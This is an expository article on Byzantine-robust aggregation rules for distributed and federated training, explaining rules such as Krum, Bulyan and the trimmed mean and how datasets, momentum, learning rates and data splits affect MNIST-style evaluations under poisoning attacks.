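# Evaluating Byzantine-robust aggregators on MNIST-style image classification

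## Distributed training with faulty agents

Byzantine-robust machine learning is the study of how to train one model on many machines when some may send false results. The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, "The Byzantine Generals Problem", about commanders who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. In distributed training, a Byzantine machine may have a hardware fault, hold corrupted data or belong to an attacker. Researchers treat these cases alike by assuming that the machine can send anything, and they study what the other machines can still learn.

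The problem is most pressing in federated learning, where phones, hospitals or banks send model updates, but not their data, to a central server. The server's operator cannot look inside those devices, and outsiders can easily reprogram them, as Chen, Su and Xu (2017) warned in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Most defences change what the server does with the updates. Instead of averaging them, it uses an aggregator, a rule for computing a summary that a few false updates should not be able to shift far. Researchers usually test an aggregator by training a small image classifier, often on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, while simulated agents attack, and then measuring the classifier's accuracy.

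### One round of training

An agent is any participant that computes on its own data; papers also say worker, client, node or device. There are n agents, of which f are Byzantine and the other n − f are honest. The model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, and the gradient of the loss is a vector of length d that points in the direction of steepest increase. Training means stepping repeatedly the other way. In distributed gradient descent, each step takes one round:

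1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ to every agent.
2. Each honest agent computes the gradient on its own data, usually on a small random batch, and returns it. A Byzantine agent returns any vector it likes.
3. The server applies an aggregator A to the vectors g₁, …, gₙ and updates the model: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·A(g₁, …, gₙ). The learning rate η sets the length of the step.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) analysed the round in this form and gave the attacker a great deal of power. Its Byzantine agents know which aggregator the server uses, can read the honest agents' vectors before choosing their own, and can coordinate. The server is reliable and uses a zero vector for any agent that sends nothing. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) added that the attacker cannot alter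 the server, impersonate honest agents or delay their messages, and later work mostly shares these limits.

Two training loops, FedSGD and FedAvg, come up constantly. In FedSGD, each agent sends one gradient per round, as in the steps above. In FedAvg, each agent takes several gradient steps on its own data and then sends the resulting model, or the change from the model it received, which reduces communication. An aggregator can replace the average in either loop, since the server receives n vectors of length d in both. The honest vectors tend to differ more under FedAvg because each agent's model has moved further towards fitting its own data. Papers do not always use the two names reliably. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) gives the title "Federated Averaging" to an algorithm in which each agent returns a single gradient, which is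 FedSGD.

### Why the plain average fails

Suppose agent n is Byzantine and wants the average to equal some vector u. It sends

gₙ = n·u − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁),

and the average (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n is then exactly u. If u is the reverse of the honest gradient, the model climbs the loss instead of descending it. Blanchard and colleagues proved the same for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so reweighting the agents does not help unless the server already knows which one to ignore. The attacker does not strictly need to read the other vectors, either. Honest gradients scatter around a common mean when agents hold similar data, and an attacker with some data of its own can estimate that mean.

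A useful aggregator therefore has to be non-linear and still let the model learn. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) remarked in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server outputting zero every round is immune to every attack but returns an untrained model.

### The aggregators

The simplest robust rules work on one coordinate at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values in each coordinate. The trimmed mean sorts these values, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. The intuition for both is that a wildly false value ends up at an extreme, where it has no weight, and a false value that survives must lie among honest ones.

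Yin and colleagues studied the case where each agent holds m independent examples from the same distribution. They showed that for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum), no algorithm can guarantee an error of smaller order than (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm). The first term is the unavoidable error due to the Byzantine agents, and the second is the ordinary sampling error of all the data pooled together. The trimmed mean reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors. The median has an extra error term of order 1/m, which matters when each agent holds few examples. But the median needs no estimate of f, while the trimmed mean needs an upper bound on f and loses accuracy if that bound is much too high.

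The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point y that minimises the sum of distances ‖y − g₁‖ + … + ‖y − gₙ‖. Squaring the distances would give the plain average. The geometric median is more robust because, without the square, a vector a million units away pulls on y no harder than one nearby. If a clear majority of vectors lie close together, the geometric median must lie near them. Chen and colleagues built their method on this majority-vote property. Implementations approximate the geometric median because it is awkward to compute exactly. Some use the medoid instead, which is the submitted vector with the smallest total distance to the others.

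Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, also picks one of the submitted vectors. It scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the vector with the lowest score. Krum ignores distant vectors because two colluding agents could defeat a score that summed the squared distances to all the others. One agent would send a very remote vector to shift the centre of the whole set, and the other would send a vector at the shifted centre, which would then be selected. The proof requires n > 2f + 2, a slightly stricter condition than an honest majority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) removes this gap by describing a version of Krum that discards only the f farthest vectors when scoring, instead of f + 1, and proving it robust for every f < n/2.

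Krum keeps one gradient and discards the other n − 1, so it learns slowly when nobody is attacking. The *Supplementary proofs* for AggregaThor, a Byzantine-resilient training system, give this as the reason for Multi-Krum, which averages the vectors with the lowest scores. The user sets how many vectors to keep, and n − f is a common choice.

Bulyan was designed to counter an attack on these earlier rules. The attack works because two vectors can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every coordinate or enormously in one. With d coordinates, ordinary scatter of size δ in each adds up to a distance of about δ√d, and an attacker can put a deviation of that size into a single coordinate. The MNIST network of El Mhamdi and colleagues had about 80,000 parameters, so one entry could be off by some 280 times the normal scatter without the vector being unusually far from the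 others. They ran 30 honest agents against 27 Byzantine ones and stopped the attack after 50 rounds. The models trained with Krum and with the medoid had still not recovered 950 rounds later.

Bulyan has two stages. First it applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen vector from the pool to a selection, until the selection holds n − 2f vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. If a vector passes the first stage with one extreme entry, the second stage discards that entry. Bulyan also has a stricter requirement, n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the agents may be Byzantine. With 30 honest and 9 Byzantine agents, the most that 39 agents allow, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging the honest gradients alone. Krum and the medoid failed in that test at an initial learning rate of 1. At 0.2 they withstood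 the same attack but learned slowly.

Lee and colleagues classify the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and geometric median as weak aggregators because the bounds on their worst-case error grow with √d, and d can exceed a billion in large networks. Their rule, RandEigen, finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and removes those that lie far along it. Its error bound does not grow with d. The proof covers only Byzantine fractions below one twelfth, though their experiments went up to one fifth.

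Centered clipping takes a different approach and limits how far any vector can pull. The server starts from a guess v, normally the aggregate of the previous round, and corrects it:

v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

A vector within distance τ of v counts in full. One farther away counts as if it lay at distance τ in the same direction, so a single false vector can shift the result by at most τ/n, however long it is. The server may repeat the correction several times per round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) combines the rule with worker momentum, in which each agent sends a running average of its recent gradients. This reduces the noise that could otherwise hide false vectors. In the paper's tests, accuracy stayed good for τ of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and for one, three or five corrections, even without momentum. That stability depends partly on what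 the attackers send, because if τ is larger than every vector's distance from v, nothing is clipped and the rule gives the plain average.

### Preparing the vectors first

Robust rules identify false vectors by their distance from the rest. This goes wrong when honest vectors are also far apart, for example because agents hold different mixes of classes. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for these experiments, describes the remedy as pre-aggregation, in which the server makes the vectors more alike before applying its aggregator.

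Bucketing shuffles the vectors, splits them into buckets of s, and passes on the n/s bucket averages. Averaging s independent honest vectors divides their variance by s. But one false vector corrupts its bucket's average, so clean buckets are guaranteed to form a majority only if f < n/(2s). Chen and colleagues had already used a similar method in 2017, averaging gradients in batches before taking the geometric median. Yin and colleagues objected that one Byzantine agent in every batch is enough to break it.

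Nearest-neighbor mixing, the method that gives *Fixing by Mixing* its title, keeps all n vectors but replaces each with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself. Each honest vector has at least n − f − 1 other honest vectors to mix with, so the mixing moves it towards them. Each Byzantine vector is averaged in the same way, and since only f agents are Byzantine, at least n − 2f of the vectors in its average are honest.

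### The limit at one half

All of these rules require an honest majority, and no rule of the same kind can avoid that requirement. If n = 2f, half of the agents could send a vector a and the other half b. Either half could be the honest one, so the true gradient could be a or b. The server receives the same vectors in both cases, so its rule gives the same output, which must be at least ‖a − b‖/2 from the true gradient in one of them. Attackers can send a vector arbitrarily far from the honest one, so the possible error is unbounded. El Mhamdi and colleagues trace this limit to Peter Rousseeuw's work on robust statistics in the 1980s, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls f < n/2 the optimal tolerance threshold.

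The argument covers rules that use only the submitted vectors. A server with trustworthy data of its own could compute a gradient and check which half agrees with it. The limit rules out a guarantee of robustness, but a weak attack by a majority may still fail.

Aggregators that rely on an honest majority also need one in each round. Federated systems often sample only some of their agents each round, and a small sample can contain mostly Byzantine agents even when they are a minority overall. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that a method can be Byzantine-robust under this kind of sampling if it clips the differences between successive gradients.

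### A worked example

González and colleagues give a small worked example. Three honest agents send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), whose mean is (4, 5, 6). One Byzantine agent sends that mean with its sign flipped, (−4, −5, −6). The plain average of the four vectors is (2, 2.5, 3), half the honest mean. The trimmed mean with f = 1 drops the smallest and largest values in each coordinate. The first coordinates are −4, 1, 4 and 7, so it averages 1 and 4 to get 2.5. Doing the same for the other coordinates gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5).

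So the trimmed mean reduces the damage but doesn't remove it, because it discards an honest high value along with the false low one, which biases the result low. Nearest-neighbor mixing removes the remaining error completely here. Each honest vector's nearest neighbors are the other two honest vectors, so all three become (4, 5, 6). The false vector becomes (1/3, 2/3, 1), and the trimmed mean of the four mixtures is (4, 5, 6). Bucketing in pairs would not help, because the false vector would corrupt one of the two buckets, which is already half of them.

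Other aggregation rules give different results, and a different false vector can reverse their ranking. The table adds a second attack, in which the Byzantine agent copies the honest vector (1, 2, 3). The original Krum needs more than four agents when f = 1, so the Krum entries use the adapted version. The number after each semicolon is the distance from the honest mean.

| Rule | False vector (−4, −5, −6) | False vector (1, 2, 3) |
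|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (2, 2.5, 3); 4.39 | (3.25, 4.25, 5.25); 1.30 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5); 2.60 | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5); 2.60 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5); 2.60 | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5); 2.60 |
| Geometric median | (4, 5, 6); 0 | any point from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6); 0 to 5.20 |
| Krum, adapted | (4, 5, 6); 0 | (1, 2, 3); 5.20 |

Krum recovers the honest mean exactly in the first column, partly because one honest vector happens to equal that mean. In the second column it does far worse than the plain average, because Krum favors vectors with close neighbors, and the copy and its original are identical. An example with four vectors of length three is weak evidence about training a network, but it shows why a result against one attack is also weak evidence about a rule's robustness.

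### The datasets, and how MNIST became the custom

Most of these tests use one of three image datasets. Each has ten classes of equal or nearly equal size, so the chance level (the accuracy of a classifier that ignores its input) is about 10%. The accuracies below are rough figures for models trained to completion with no agent attacking.

| Dataset | Content | Training / test images | Typical attack-free accuracy |
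|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, grey | 60,000 / 10,000 | About 92% for a linear model, 99% for a small convolutional network |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags, 28 × 28 pixels, grey | 60,000 / 10,000 | About 84% for a linear model, 90% or a little more for a small convolutional network |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, colour | 50,000 / 10,000 | About 70–80% for a small convolutional network, 95% for a larger residual network |

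Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, so an experimenter can swap one for the other without changing the model. CIFAR-10 is considerably harder and needs a larger network.

The field has used MNIST since its first papers. The March 2017 preprint on Krum was purely theoretical. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues' *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the version that appeared at the NIPS conference that December, added experiments on MNIST and on spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. The NIPS reviewers were sceptical of these experiments. One observed that such datasets fit on a single machine and so don't need distributed training, and suggested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 as the next step. Another complained that Krum performed far worse than averaging when there was no attack and only became worthwhile once a third of the agents were Byzantine.

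Yin and colleagues used MNIST the following year and reported their results in a form that is still easy to recognise. They split the 60,000 training images at random into equal shares, one per agent. Their Byzantine agents followed the procedure faithfully but on wrong labels, with every digit y replaced by 9 − y. They then compared averaging without an attack, averaging under attack, and the two robust rules under attack:

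| Model and agents | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 Byzantine | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

When one agent in ten trained on mislabelled data, the averaged network lost 17 points of accuracy, and the trimmed mean recovered most of that loss. The attack was mild, however. The false gradients were moderate in size and were not designed to exploit the aggregator, and even models trained with plain averaging classified three quarters of the images correctly. The baselines were also low for MNIST. In another experiment in the paper, where each agent trained a complete model and the server combined them once, logistic regression reached 91.8% without an attack, which suggests that the runs in the table stopped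 before training had finished.

González and colleagues credit these two groups with formalizing the problem, and later authors adopted both their theory and the dataset they used. In 2018, El Mhamdi and colleagues kept MNIST and added CIFAR-10, much as the reviewer had suggested. Seven years later, the ByzFL code sample for dividing data among agents still loads MNIST.

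## Choosing the dataset, model and training recipe

The dataset, the network and the way the agents train can each change a model's accuracy under attack by tens of percentage points, even with the same aggregator. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that about 30% relied on MNIST. They call MNIST "intrinsically robust", meaning the task is so simple that a model may withstand an attack even if its defence doesn't work. About 40% of the papers used FedSGD, which Khan and colleagues consider needlessly slow. They also criticise the field for using uniform data splits, weak attacks and small simulations.

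### What changes with the dataset

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, with 20% of the agents Byzantine. FEMNIST has 62 classes of handwritten letters and digits and groups the characters by writer. The attackers used Stat-Opt, which pushes every coordinate against the direction of the honest mean and has a version for the trimmed mean. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by up to about 50 points, while MNIST accuracy under FedAvg barely changed.

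The paper gives two figures for that MNIST accuracy loss, both small. In one passage the loss is below 1%, and in another accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, although both passages describe the same graph. Rounding doesn't fully explain the difference, since any two numbers that round to 98 and 96 differ by more than 1. Two points is the safer figure to quote because the paper gives the accuracies behind it.

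The runs differed in more than the dataset. The CIFAR-10 runs used a residual network, while the MNIST and FEMNIST runs used a small convolutional one. The FEMNIST runs had 300 agents and the others had 100, and the number of rounds also differed. Some of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the network or the length of training.

There are still good reasons to expect an easy dataset to resist attack. A linear model reaches about 92% on MNIST, so an attacker has to damage a larger network badly before its accuracy drops far. Khan and colleagues add that honest updates lie close together on simple tasks, which makes a false one stand out. They saw this with FLDetector, a defence that predicts each agent's next update from its earlier ones and removes agents whose updates stray from the prediction. In tests with slightly corrupted images or labels, FLDetector caught every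 attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, a failure that tests on the first two datasets alone would not have revealed.

MNIST models are not immune, however: plain averaging lost 17 points in Yin and colleagues' test with wrong labels.

Papers also differ in which MNIST images they use and how they split them. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) describes a small test with ten agents on a 42,000-image version from Kaggle. Khan and colleagues pooled all 70,000 images and divided each agent's share into training, test and validation sets in the ratio 10:1:1, which leaves about 5,800 test images instead of the standard 10,000. Accuracy differences of a percentage point or less between papers may come from choices like these.

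### The case for MNIST

The main argument for MNIST is that it allows many runs. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) presents a software suite for testing attacks and defences. The suite's sample configuration combines five numbers of attackers, three aggregators, three momentum settings and two attacks, which makes 90 runs, or 450 if each is repeated with five random seeds, as Li and colleagues do by default. With a small network on MNIST, a group with a single graphics card can run such a grid. By comparing the runs, the group can find which setting caused a change in accuracy, which it couldn't do with one run on a large model.

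In *TinyGuard*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) defend their use of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST on similar grounds. They say that familiar datasets allow controlled, reproducible tests and direct comparison with earlier methods, without the complications of large-scale data. They also argue that the choice of dataset mainly affects how training proceeds and has less effect on whether their detection method is valid.

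Their own results support part of this case, because two standard aggregation rules did perform differently on MNIST. The table gives accuracy when 10 of the 50 agents are Byzantine and send their updates with the sign reversed. ViT-Lite is a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Dataset and network | Trimmed mean | Krum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 94.9% | 68.6% | 26.3 |
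| MNIST, ViT-Lite | 77.9% | 72.0% | 5.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 78.7% | 30.7% | 48.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ViT-Lite | 74.3% | 69.4% | 4.9 |

With the convolutional network, Krum's weakness was visible on MNIST but clearer on Fashion-MNIST. So a difference between rules can be smaller on MNIST and still show up. MNIST is most useful for finding failures, since there is little reason to use a rule that fails on such an easy task. A high score is much weaker evidence that a rule is robust, especially if the plain average scores just as well under the same attack. Running the same grid on Fashion-MNIST takes little more compute, and Khan and colleagues recommend adding CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and tasks that don't involve images.

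### The network

In the same table, replacing the convolutional network with ViT-Lite nearly closed the gap between the two rules. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that transformers usually need far more data than MNIST provides, and ViT-Lite stayed below 80% accuracy on MNIST in all of their attacked runs. When the network itself limits accuracy that much, a better aggregator can improve it only slightly.

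Model size also affects how much an attacker can hide. In a model with d parameters, the deviation that fits into one coordinate is about √d times the normal scatter, or 280 times in the MNIST network of El Mhamdi and colleagues. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) uses a convolutional network with 421,642 parameters for MNIST and a residual network with 11.2 million for CIFAR-10, which gives factors of about 650 and 3,300. These factors are geometric limits and don't predict how much an attack will reduce accuracy, but they do mean that the larger network is harder to protect with a distance-based rule.

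Some failures come from numerical instability in the network. Li and colleagues found that random noise from 10% of the agents defeated four robust rules on Fashion-MNIST. The honest agents' gradients had exploded, growing so large that training could not settle. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, made training more stable, and so did batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. An experimenter who leaves out both may blame the aggregator for a weakness that an ordinary training recipe would have fixed.

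### The length of the run

Khan and colleagues also compared FedSGD with FedAvg. The three rows below are for MNIST under the Stat-Opt attack. The first comes from an earlier study of FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack, and the other two are Khan and colleagues' own results.

| Training loop | Rounds | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD, original FedRecover study | 2,000 | 96% | 81% |
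| FedSGD, Khan and colleagues | 2,000 | 92% | 80% |
| FedAvg, Khan and colleagues | 50 | 98% | 96% |

They attribute the difference to FedAvg's fast convergence, which gives the attacker less time to do damage. A robust aggregator usually lets some error through, and an attacker can push that error in the same direction every round. If the aggregate is off by the same vector e every round, the errors alone move the model by ηTe after T rounds at learning rate η. Honest gradients counteract this drift, so it need not grow without limit, but it can keep the model away from the parameters it would otherwise reach.

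The honest agents may have taken a similar number of gradient steps in both loops. Each had about 580 training images, or 18 batches of 32. If they made one or two passes over the data per round, as Khan and colleagues did on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, 50 rounds of FedAvg would contain roughly 900 or 1,800 gradient steps per agent, compared with 2,000 for FedSGD. Yet the attackers could intervene 2,000 times in FedSGD and only 50 times in FedAvg.

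This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Khan and colleagues tuned FedAvg for accuracy but took their FedSGD settings from earlier papers. Each FedAvg message also combines many gradient steps, so a single false message can do more harm. A cleaner test would keep one training loop and vary only the number of rounds.

Other experiments suggest that FedAvg is not always safer. When Li and colleagues had agents take one local step per round, sign flipping did little harm to most rules. With 20 local steps on Fashion-MNIST, the same attack caused a large drop for most defences once 15% of the agents were Byzantine. In *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes an aggregator of that name, FedAvg appeared to improve robustness when agents held similar data but gave no consistent benefit when their data differed. A result for one training loop therefore needs to be checked in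 the other.

### Momentum

Momentum averages gradients over several rounds, and its effects differ greatly depending on whether the agents or the server do the averaging. With client momentum, which is the worker momentum used with centered clipping, each agent updates m ← βm + (1 − β)g with its latest gradient g and sends m. If the noise in successive gradients is independent, this divides the noise variance by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for β = 0.9, so the honest vectors scatter less than a quarter as widely. With server momentum, the server averages its own aggregates over time. The vectors entering the aggregator are as scattered as before, and an attack that shifts the aggregate in the same direction every round survives the averaging.

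Li and colleagues measured the difference by training a residual network on CIFAR-10 with 60 agents. The attackers used ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), which places the false vector a small distance from the honest mean so that the spread of the honest vectors conceals it. The table shows accuracy when 20% of the agents are Byzantine, and the ± values are standard deviations.

| Aggregator | No momentum | Server momentum | Client momentum |
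|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73.50% ± 0.91 | 59.92% ± 1.36 | 85.88% ± 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | 66.69% ± 0.47 | 41.32% ± 4.75 | 81.72% ± 0.44 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.85% ± 10.7 | 14.29% ± 6.23 | 52.22% ± 3.73 |

Client momentum helped every rule, as expected from the argument about scatter. It nearly doubled the median's accuracy, while server momentum halved it. The median's results varied a lot between runs, so the harm from server momentum is clearer for the trimmed mean, which lost 25 points. The plain average did best in all three columns, so replacing it with a robust rule didn't help against this attack. Adding client momentum to the average gained 12 points.

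Li and colleagues conclude that server momentum makes models more vulnerable, but their results depend on the number of attackers. With 10% Byzantine attackers, server momentum raised accuracy from 86.05% to 88.46% for the plain average and from 85.98% to 87.81% for the trimmed mean, and lowered it only for the median. Step size may also affect the results. In the most common implementation of server momentum, an update direction that repeats every round grows to 1/(1 − β) times its original size, or ten times for β = 0.9. Unless the experimenter lowers the learning rate to match, the effect of momentum is mixed with the effect of larger steps.

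Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, report that server momentum mostly raised accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their setting is unusual because the server adds random noise to each aggregate to protect the agents' privacy. The server also mixes the previous aggregate into every agent's message before aggregating. For the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, this gives the same result as mixing in the previous aggregate afterwards, because shifting and shrinking all the messages equally does the same to the output. Mixing reduces the influence of each agent's new message in any one round, so the server needs less noise to conceal it. Without that noise, server momentum may not bring the same gain in accuracy.

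Client momentum can also reduce accuracy. Malinovsky and colleagues varied the weight given to the newest gradient (1 − β in the formula above). They trained on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, using a geometric median with bucketing and an attack aimed against the honest mean. Ordinary gradient descent reached 24.8% accuracy with a weight of 0.1 and 40.9% without momentum. Muon, an optimizer that reshapes each layer's update before applying it, did best at a weight of 0.3, with 82.7%. They kept the learning rates fixed across weights, so retuning might have changed the order. Papers that use momentum should report the coefficient and who applies it.

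### Batch size and learning rate

A larger batch also reduces the scatter of honest gradients, since the standard deviation of the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Going from 32 to 128 images halves the standard deviation. This should help an aggregator against attacks that keep malicious gradients within the range of the noise, but it does not reduce differences caused by the agents' own data.

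Experiments in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) seem to contradict this. They test backdoor attacks, which make a model misclassify only images that contain a chosen trigger. When honest agents cut their batch size from 128 to 32, the attack's success rate fell by up to 36 points. Raising their local passes over the data from 2 to 20 lowered it by up to 71 points. Accuracy on normal images changed by less than one point in both cases. Smaller batches at a fixed number of passes mean more gradient steps, which likely lets honest agents move the model further each round and outweigh the attacker. The result may not carry over to attacks on overall accuracy, but it shows that changing the batch size under FedAvg also changes the number of steps unless the experimenter holds that number fixed.

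The learning rate multiplies every error that gets past the aggregator, so it can determine whether a rule appears to work. El Mhamdi and colleagues saw Krum fail at a rate of 1 and withstand the same attack at 0.2. If the rate is too low, the model may look weak because it hasn't finished learning. Malinovsky and colleagues tuned their rates on CIFAR-10 and reused them on MNIST, where they trained for 300 rounds. The table gives accuracy with the same aggregator throughout and with five of 25 agents sending the honest agents' mean with its sign reversed.

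| Optimizer on MNIST | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 86.4% | 65.6% |
| Normalized gradient descent | 95.3% | 87.5% |
| Muon | 99.0% | 97.4% |

A small convolutional network should reach about 99% on MNIST, so the first row starts from a poorly trained model. A reader might judge the aggregator weak from that row alone or excellent from the last row alone. The optimizers themselves and the borrowed learning rates may each explain part of the difference.

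Two published procedures show how to tune more fairly. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) describes tuning each method's learning rate and momentum separately under a severe sign-flipping attack. For their main CIFAR-10 tests, Malinovsky and colleagues tried five learning rates per optimizer and measured validation accuracy both without an attack and under one attack. For each optimizer, they kept the rate with the highest accuracy in its worse condition, which guards against choosing a rate that works in only one. Both procedures tune against an attack, so a fair test also needs attacks not used in tuning.

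Incomplete recipes make results hard to reproduce. Khan and colleagues couldn't match the FedRecover study's Fashion-MNIST accuracy at its stated learning rate and had to use one ten times higher. Mahdavi and colleagues tested their own method on MNIST with 50 agents, 20% of them flipping signs, and reported 95.3% accuracy in the main comparison but 67.8% in a later test of the method's settings. They don't explain what changed.

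### Adding attackers or replacing honest agents

Many papers plot accuracy against the number of Byzantine agents, f, which experimenters can raise in two ways. A fixed-total design keeps the total number of agents, n, constant and replaces honest agents with attackers, so with 25 agents, raising f from 5 to 8 reduces the number of honest agents from 20 to 17. A fixed-honest design adds attackers to a constant number of honest agents. With 20 honest agents, five attackers make up 20% of the total and 19 make up 49%.

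The fixed-total design mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of losing training data. Suppose 25 agents share the 60,000 MNIST training images equally. If eight become Byzantine and their images go unused, the honest agents train on only 40,800. Accuracy could fall a little even if the attackers sent nothing harmful. An experimenter can avoid this loss by dividing all the images among the honest agents, but then each honest agent's share grows with f.

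Malinovsky and colleagues took this second approach in their main CIFAR-10 tests. With 45,000 training images, each honest agent held about 1,800 in runs without an attack, 2,250 with five attackers and 2,650 with eight. They point out that their plot of accuracy against f therefore reflects changes in the honest data as well as the attack. The aggregator's guarantee also stopped holding as f rose, because they averaged messages in pairs before aggregating, and eight attackers can contaminate eight of the resulting 13 groups, which is more than half.

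For a cleaner comparison, further tests used 20 honest agents whose data and batches stayed the same in every run. Five more messages were either harmless or false, which kept the total at 25. In one of these tests, the attacker tried four false vectors on the geometric median each round and sent the one that did the most damage. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median and from 88.7% to 10.0% with the plain average. Since the honest agents didn't change between runs, the false messages caused the whole drop.

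The harmless messages in that control were copies of the honest mean. They leave the plain average unchanged, but they would make a rule such as Krum look better than it is, because Krum would probably select one of the copies and so recover the exact mean. A run with only the 20 honest agents is a useful second baseline for such rules.

Replacing honest agents represents an attacker who takes over existing participants, such as hospitals in a consortium, and removes their data from training. Adding attackers to a fixed set of honest agents represents someone who joins an open system with fake accounts. The second design is usually better for comparing aggregators, because it separates the harm done by false messages from the loss of honest data.

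## Splitting the data across agents

MNIST is a single collection, so anyone simulating several agents has to decide which images each one holds. In an IID (independent and identically distributed) split, all agents hold roughly the same mix of digits, while in a heterogeneous split the mixes differ, as they would between hospitals with different patients. The choice can decide the result. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an attack called MinSum on MNIST against many defences and found an average accuracy of 87.9% with IID data and 26.0% with heterogeneous data. Yet about half of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used IID splits, which are the easiest to defend.

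### Five ways to divide 60,000 images

For an IID split, the experimenter shuffles the N training images and divides them equally among the h agents that receive data. With ten such agents, each gets 6,000 images, including about 600 of each digit. The digit counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of only about 22.

The opposite extreme is to sort the images by label and cut them into h equal pieces, called shards. With ten agents, each gets mostly one digit. The cuts don't fall exactly between digits because some digits are more common than others in MNIST, so the fifth agent gets 5,246 fours and 754 threes. A milder version, introduced with FedAvg, cuts more shards than there are agents and gives each agent several. If 100 agents each get two of 200 shards at random, most have two digits.

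Gamma-similarity combines the two methods. The experimenter distributes a fraction γ of the images at random, then sorts the rest by label and cuts them into shards. Each agent gets γN/h random images and (1 − γ)N/h sorted ones. With ten agents and γ = 0.33, each agent gets 1,980 random images and 4,020 sorted ones. The random images include about 198 of each digit, so an agent whose shard is all fours has about 4,218 fours, or 70% of its data. Setting γ = 1 gives an IID split, and γ = 0 gives a fully sorted one.

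The biased-group split comes from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019). It divides the agents into as many groups as there are classes and sends an image with label l to group l with probability q. The paper gives no formula for the other groups, but if they are treated equally, each must receive the image with probability (1 − q)/9 when there are ten classes. Khan and colleagues give q/9 instead, which looks like a mistake because the ten probabilities would then add up to 2q, which equals 1 only when q = 0.5. Each image then goes to a random agent in its group. With 100 agents and q = 0.5, Fang and colleagues' default, each agent holds about 300 images of its group's digit and 33 of every other digit. At q = 0.1 the split is IID.

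The Dirichlet split uses a probability distribution that produces random lists of shares adding up to 1. A parameter α controls how even the shares are. There are two versions, and the value of α alone doesn't tell a reader which one a paper used:

- **Shares of each class over agents.** For each class c, draw (p₁, …, pₕ) from Dirichlet(α, …, α) and give agent i the fraction pᵢ of that class's images. This uses every image once, but some agents get far more data than others.
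- **Class mix drawn per agent.** For each agent, draw (r₀, …, r₉) from Dirichlet(α, …, α) and fill a fixed quota of images in those proportions. All agents get the same amount, but a class may run out, in which case the experimenter has to reuse images or adjust the mix.

With ten agents and ten classes, each share averages 0.1 in both versions and has variance 0.09/(1 + 10α), so its standard deviation is 0.21 at α = 0.1 and 0.03 at α = 10. In the first version, an agent's dataset averages 6,000 images, with a standard deviation of about 4,000 at α = 0.1 and about 570 at α = 10.

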